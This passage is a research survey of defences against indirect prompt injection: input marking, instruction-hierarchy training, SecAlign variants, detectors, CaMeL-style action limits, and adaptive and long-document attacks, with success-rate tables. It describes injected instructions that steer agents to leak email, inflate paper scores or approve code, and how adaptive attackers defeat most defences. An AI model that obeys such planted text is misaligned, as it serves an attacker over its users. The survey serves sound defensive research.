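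## Which defences work, and how well were they tested?

Developers can try to stop planted instructions at several points. The application can mark outside text before the model reads it, or a detector can screen it. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in that text, and the surrounding software can restrict what happens if the model follows them anyway. Most of these defences did well in their developers' own tests, but many did much worse when other researchers attacked them harder or used longer documents.

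### Marking untrusted text

To make outside text look different from the developer's, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed altering it before the model reads it and explaining the alteration in the system prompt. There are three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol throughout the document, for example in place of every space.
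- **Encoding** converts the whole document into another notation that a capable model can read.

Microsoft researchers tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a particular word. They counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its real task. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attack worked 50% to 60% of the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiting halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

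Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them badly because the model made decoding mistakes, although GPT-4 handled encoding well. Encoding also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo its lowest attack rates, but Hines and colleagues advise against using it with that model. These rates probably overstate how well encoding prevents attacks, because a model that misreads a document may also misread the attack in it.

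The researchers don't recommend delimiting, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can copy them. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. If the marker is k symbols from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing it, which is 1 in 3.2 million for five symbols from a set of 20. But an attacker doesn't need to forge the marker if the marked text can still get the model to follow its instructions.

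Hines and colleagues thought the marks helped the model tell sources apart, but said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting worked. Google tried a version that inserted marks every eight characters in an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If so, the marks disrupt particular wordings more than they help the model tell sources apart, and a differently worded attack might get through.

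The Microsoft team compared spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices but at different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but callers learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel. The researchers would like a similar separation in language models, but saw no straightforward way to achieve it with current designs.

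### Training the model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that prompt injection works because models give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. The researchers, all at OpenAI, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system message first, the user second and tool results last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher ones, such as a user's request that a car sales assistant speak Spanish. If the instructions conflict, it should ignore the lower-ranked one, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

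"The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024) used two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The researchers also trained a second model to write realistic injections for web pages, rewarding it when it confused the first model.

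Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. General ability hardly changed, but the trained model refused more often on two sets of harmless requests designed to look like attacks or to probe the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues were confident that more training data would fix this, but expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

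The model learned to ignore every instruction on a web page or in a tool result. That rule is too blunt for a coding agent, which is supposed to follow instructions in a README or a skill file. Ranking instructions on more levels might help. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published method had gone beyond three or four levels, and proposes five, treating violations of the highest-ranked instructions as the most severe. Testing also becomes harder, because five levels make ten pairs that can conflict.

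### From structured queries to Meta-SecAlign

Related work led by Sizhe Chen at the University of California, Berkeley, uses just two levels, the prompt and the data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) has the application send the two separately. A program then joins them with reserved separators and deletes any copies of those separators from the data. The researchers also trained the model to ignore extra instructions placed in the data.

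With this defence, every handwritten attack on Llama and Mistral models succeeded less than 2% of the time, with little or no loss of quality. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack that used a language model to refine the injected text, but only from 97% to 58% for one that used the target model's own internal calculations.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suggested that StruQ was fragile because the model saw only good replies in training. SecAlign shows it a good and a bad reply to the same input. Call the input x, the reply to the real request y_w, and the reply to the planted instruction y_l. Training minimises

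loss = −log σ(β × [r(y_w) − r(y_l)]), where r(y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Before training, both values of r are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

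Handwritten attacks now failed every time, and the strongest automated attack succeeded 8% of the time on Llama 3 8B. The model's usefulness seemed unchanged. A larger test showed otherwise. In AgentDojo, an agent uses tools for tasks such as reading files and making payments. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, whose figures here come from a 2026 revision, report these results for Llama 3.3 70B:

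| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |

SecAlign stopped every attack but left the model barely able to do anything else. Its training examples always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's context window was often the user's request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data and uses the original model's replies as training examples. Varying the position alone raised task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%.

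Meta-SecAlign improved on the undefended model only for Llama 3.3 70B, which had been failing to call tools or repeating itself. On three other models, it lowered task completion by one or two points, a much smaller drop than SecAlign caused.

The same study ran the tests on commercial models, placing the hostile text in a tool result:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
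|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (tool use) | 20.4% | 0.2% | 27.9% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| WASP (web browsing) | 2.4% | 0% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 0% |
| SEP (separating instructions from data) | 37.4% | 52.6% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 4.0% |

The newer commercial models resisted attacks on agents much better than the older ones, but on SEP they still followed more than half of the planted instructions. The two companies may have trained their models mainly on agent tasks, where an injection does the most harm. The tests used attacks fixed in advance and included no Anthropic model, and the commercial products may have had extra filters. The figures predate OpenAI's GPT-6.

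### Detecting planted instructions

A detector checks outside text and, if the text seems to contain an injection, blocks it or stops the agent. The simplest detectors are small language models trained on harmless and hostile examples. Others look for an injection's effects. DataSentinel has a model repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the outside text probably caused it.

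A detector has to tell hostile instructions from legitimate ones, and the wording may not be enough. A colleague's emailed request to delete a file, for example, is normal if the user asked the agent to deal with that email. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a second model the user's task, the agent's proposed action and a list of written rules. It also gives that model the few passages that seem to have influenced the action most, rather than the whole context window. It selects these passages using the attention between the action and earlier text.

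On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of two fixed attacks from 22% to 1% and 0%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. With PromptGuard, an ordinary classifier, 13% of the attacks still succeeded and task completion fell to 40%. When a small model summarised long government reports, two attacks succeeded 86% and 89% of the time with no defence, 86% and 83% with PromptGuard, and 6% and 0% with AgentWatcher. AgentWatcher uses attention scores to select the relevant passages, which may avoid much of the performance loss that guardrail classifiers show on long inputs, but only if the scores identify the right passages.

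### Limiting what the assistant may do

Marking, training and detection all depend on a model judging text correctly. In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which puts checks around the model in case it is fooled. CaMeL writes the assistant's plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks before every tool call whether the data may be used in that call.

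Suppose a user asks an assistant to send meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contain a planted instruction to send them to a stranger. According to Wang and colleagues, CaMeL's email policy requires the recipient to come from the user. The stranger's address came from the notes, so CaMeL blocks the message, however persuasive the instruction. Restricting which tools an agent can use is a cruder defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, an attacker can use an ordinary-looking message to leak data.

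CaMeL's rules can't stop an attack that leaves the data's route unchanged. In the AgentWatcher paper's example, the assistant sends an email to the right person but adds a fraudulent advertisement to the text. The rules probably wouldn't stop the attack on Copilot for Word either, because it changed figures in a report that was supposed to draw on the hostile document. A rule that the destination must come from the user could catch the attack that changed Tokyo to Osaka in a ChatGPT hotel search.

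This approach makes the assistant less flexible, because somebody has to write a policy for each tool and the assistant can't do useful things that the policies forbid. The protection also depends on ordinary software being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make it hard to prove where data can go, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### When the attacker adapts

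A fixed list of attacks shows whether a defence stops those attacks. A real attacker who fails will try something else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who could do this. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It used automated searches that improved an attack according to how the defence responded, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. Some of the new rates against prompt-injection defences were:

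| Defence | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor (detectors) | Above 90% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 71% |
| MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The first two defences had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, and Meta-SecAlign had reported 2%. The experiments on position also supported repeating the user's request. Repetition doesn't stop a determined attacker, though it may still help against a careless one.

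On a selected set of cases, the automated search found a working attack 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues also report that many successful injections didn't look hostile, so a detector could catch them only by blocking more harmless text.

These rates are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power and chose the method most likely to defeat each defence. For the detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually wouldn't see. A 96% success rate here therefore doesn't mean 96% of real injections would work. The researchers accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, and they warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed.

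Researchers don't agree on what counts as an adaptive attack. The Meta-SecAlign paper uses the term for a standard algorithm called GCG, which succeeded 47.1% of the time against its 70B model. Nasr and colleagues criticise defence papers for running GCG without adjusting it to the defence, and their own attack succeeded about twice as often, though on a different test. The Meta-SecAlign paper now cites their result and says that prompt injection "is not solved".

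None of the 12 defences restricted actions according to where the data came from, as CaMeL does, so the study doesn't show that such restrictions fail. It still shows that they need the same kind of test, in which an attacker who has read the policies looks for harm that the policies allow.

### Defences in long documents

Most tests of injection defences use inputs of a few hundred tokens or fewer. In LongPIBench, published in August 2026, Liu and colleagues used inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, from four kinds of work. In each, the attacker wanted a particular result:

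- **Paper review:** a score of 8 or 9 out of 9.
- **Résumé screening:** a decision that the candidate is qualified.
- **Code review:** approval of the change.
- **Email summary:** a summary that includes the attacker's link.

Each task has one synthetic and one real dataset, making eight in total. The researchers used GPT-5 to help build 100 synthetic examples per task, with long documents written section by section. The real datasets included 100 papers rejected from a 2024 machine-learning conference, résumés from a careers website, code reviews from GitHub and emails from the bankrupt company Enron.

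For the defence tests they used Llama 3.1 8B and their most effective handwritten attack, which pretended to come from someone in authority. The results on the synthetic data were:

| Task | No defence | Delimiters | Request repeated at the end | PromptLocate | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 96% | 32% | 100% |
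| Email summary | 97% | 90% | 95% | 45% | 40% |
| Code review | 94% | 93% | 92% | 47% | 71% |

PromptLocate, which finds and removes the planted passage, did best overall, but attacks still succeeded against it between a third and just over half of the time. Meta-SecAlign 8B gave no protection in two of the four tasks, although it let through at most 1% of attacks on three short benchmarks that the researchers also ran.

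These benchmarks differ in more than length. Meta-SecAlign's training examples contain planted instructions unrelated to the user's request, whereas the attacker here wants a particular answer to that request, such as a high score, which a reviewer might legitimately give. A false claim in a paper may also sway a model that ignores every command planted in it.

A separate test isolated the effect of length better by keeping the attack, the model and the papers the same and changing only how much of each paper the model received. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attack never worked with just the abstract, but it worked 2% of the time with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. PromptLocate's failure rate rose from 13% to 19% and then 45% over the same lengths. Against the undefended model, the attack worked 92% to 98% of the time at every length. Longer documents therefore weaken these defences,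 but the experiment can't show whether dilution or position is responsible.

The paper gives the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on full synthetic papers as both 100% and 78%. The attacks probably differed, but the introduction attributes the 100% to the attack that scored 78% elsewhere. The "no defence" rates for email and code match those reported for a different model, Qwen3 8B. The earlier figures for Llama, 70% and 87%, would make Meta-SecAlign's benefit smaller. On real résumés, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with no defence and 100% with Meta-SecAlign, and the researchers don't explain the increase.

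Detectors did badly too. DistilBERT flagged every harmless document, and DeBERTa missed every attack. PIShield raised no false alarms on the synthetic data but missed 13% to 85% of attacks, depending on the task. Splitting the documents into short segments, which had helped guardrail classifiers in *LongGuard*, reduced missed attacks here but increased false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 63% of harmless documents that have 100 segments. This approach is practical only if the detector has an extremely low error rate on each segment.

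These defence results come from a small open model, so they don't establish how well the leading assistants would do. Liu and colleagues warn that the 8B results may not apply even to the larger Meta-SecAlign 70B. They also tested GPT-5.6 with no added defence, and the measured attack success rate averaged 61%, compared with 8% when there was no attack. For GPT models, they put the task in the system message and the document in the user's message. OpenAI's researchers recommended that arrangement in 2024, but they ranked tool results below user messages, so GPT-5.6 might resist better if the document arrived as a tool result.

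### Keeping only the relevant text

In *MINE*, published in November, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) describe a filter that keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest, without trying to detect attacks. They assume that a planted instruction is usually unrelated to the question.

The filter splits the text into passages of at least 50 characters and, as a retriever does, converts each one and the question into lists of numbers. It then looks for a group of passages that scores highly on

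−½ log(1 − s²) − α × V,

where s is the similarity between the question and the group's average, and V measures how much the passages differ from each other. A similarity of 0.8 makes the first term 0.51, while 0.2 makes it only 0.02. The second term penalises a passage that doesn't belong with the others, and α, set to 0.4, controls the size of the penalty. The filter keeps five passages from a short text or 40 from a long one.

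The researchers tested it on 694 questions, each with a short text and a version that GPT-5.4-mini had expanded to about 4,000 words. Pairing the tests in this way means that a difference in results is unlikely to come from a difference in the questions. The table gives the average success rates of five fixed attacks on Llama 3.1 70B, and those of an adapted attack written with full knowledge of MINE:

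| Defence | Fixed, short | Fixed, long | Adapted, short | Adapted, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 75.5% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Request repeated at the end | 29.4% | 25.5% | 16.3% | 39.8% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 23.2% |

MINE did equally well on short and long texts against fixed attacks, but its failure rate against the adapted attack was almost five times as high on long texts as on short ones. A test that varied only the length or only the attacker would have missed most of this weakness.

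With no attack, MINE barely changed accuracy on the short texts (92.2%, compared with 92.5% without it). Under the adapted attack, accuracy on long texts was 65.1% with MINE and 58.5% when the application repeated the request. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack, which overstates its performance because about a third of the answers were still wrong. However, they designed the attack specifically to defeat MINE, so the other defences faced an easier test.

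MINE suits questions that a few sentences can answer. It is less suitable for reviewing a paper or summarising a long email thread, because the assistant needs most of the text. It also isn't designed to stop false statements that directly answer the user's question, as in the attacks on retrieval, because these are highly relevant.

### Better training or built-in limits?

OpenAI's researchers were optimistic about training in 2024, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on AgentDojo suggests progress since then. Training can also help with tasks for which nobody can write a useful rule, such as judging a paper. A trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

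The case for limits is that a low average success rate for attacks doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the wording or try many times. If a million assistants read a page containing a planted instruction and 0.2% obeyed it, that would be 2,000 assistants. Nasr and colleagues warn that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks repeatedly failed to protect models from new ones. Training that generated strong new attacks as it went along did help, but only against the kinds of attack it used. Nobody has shown that the same approach can cover everything a person might write to a language model.

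Few of these researchers treat training the model and restricting its actions as a strict choice. Wallace and colleagues expected agents to need other safeguards, such as asking the user to approve certain actions, and the Meta-SecAlign team regards restrictions on actions as complementary to training. They disagree more about what to rely on when the model fails. For payments, deletions and private data, the evidence favours limits that still hold after the model has been fooled. Such limits can do little when an assistant only recommends a score for a paper, so a person who has read the paper should make the decision.
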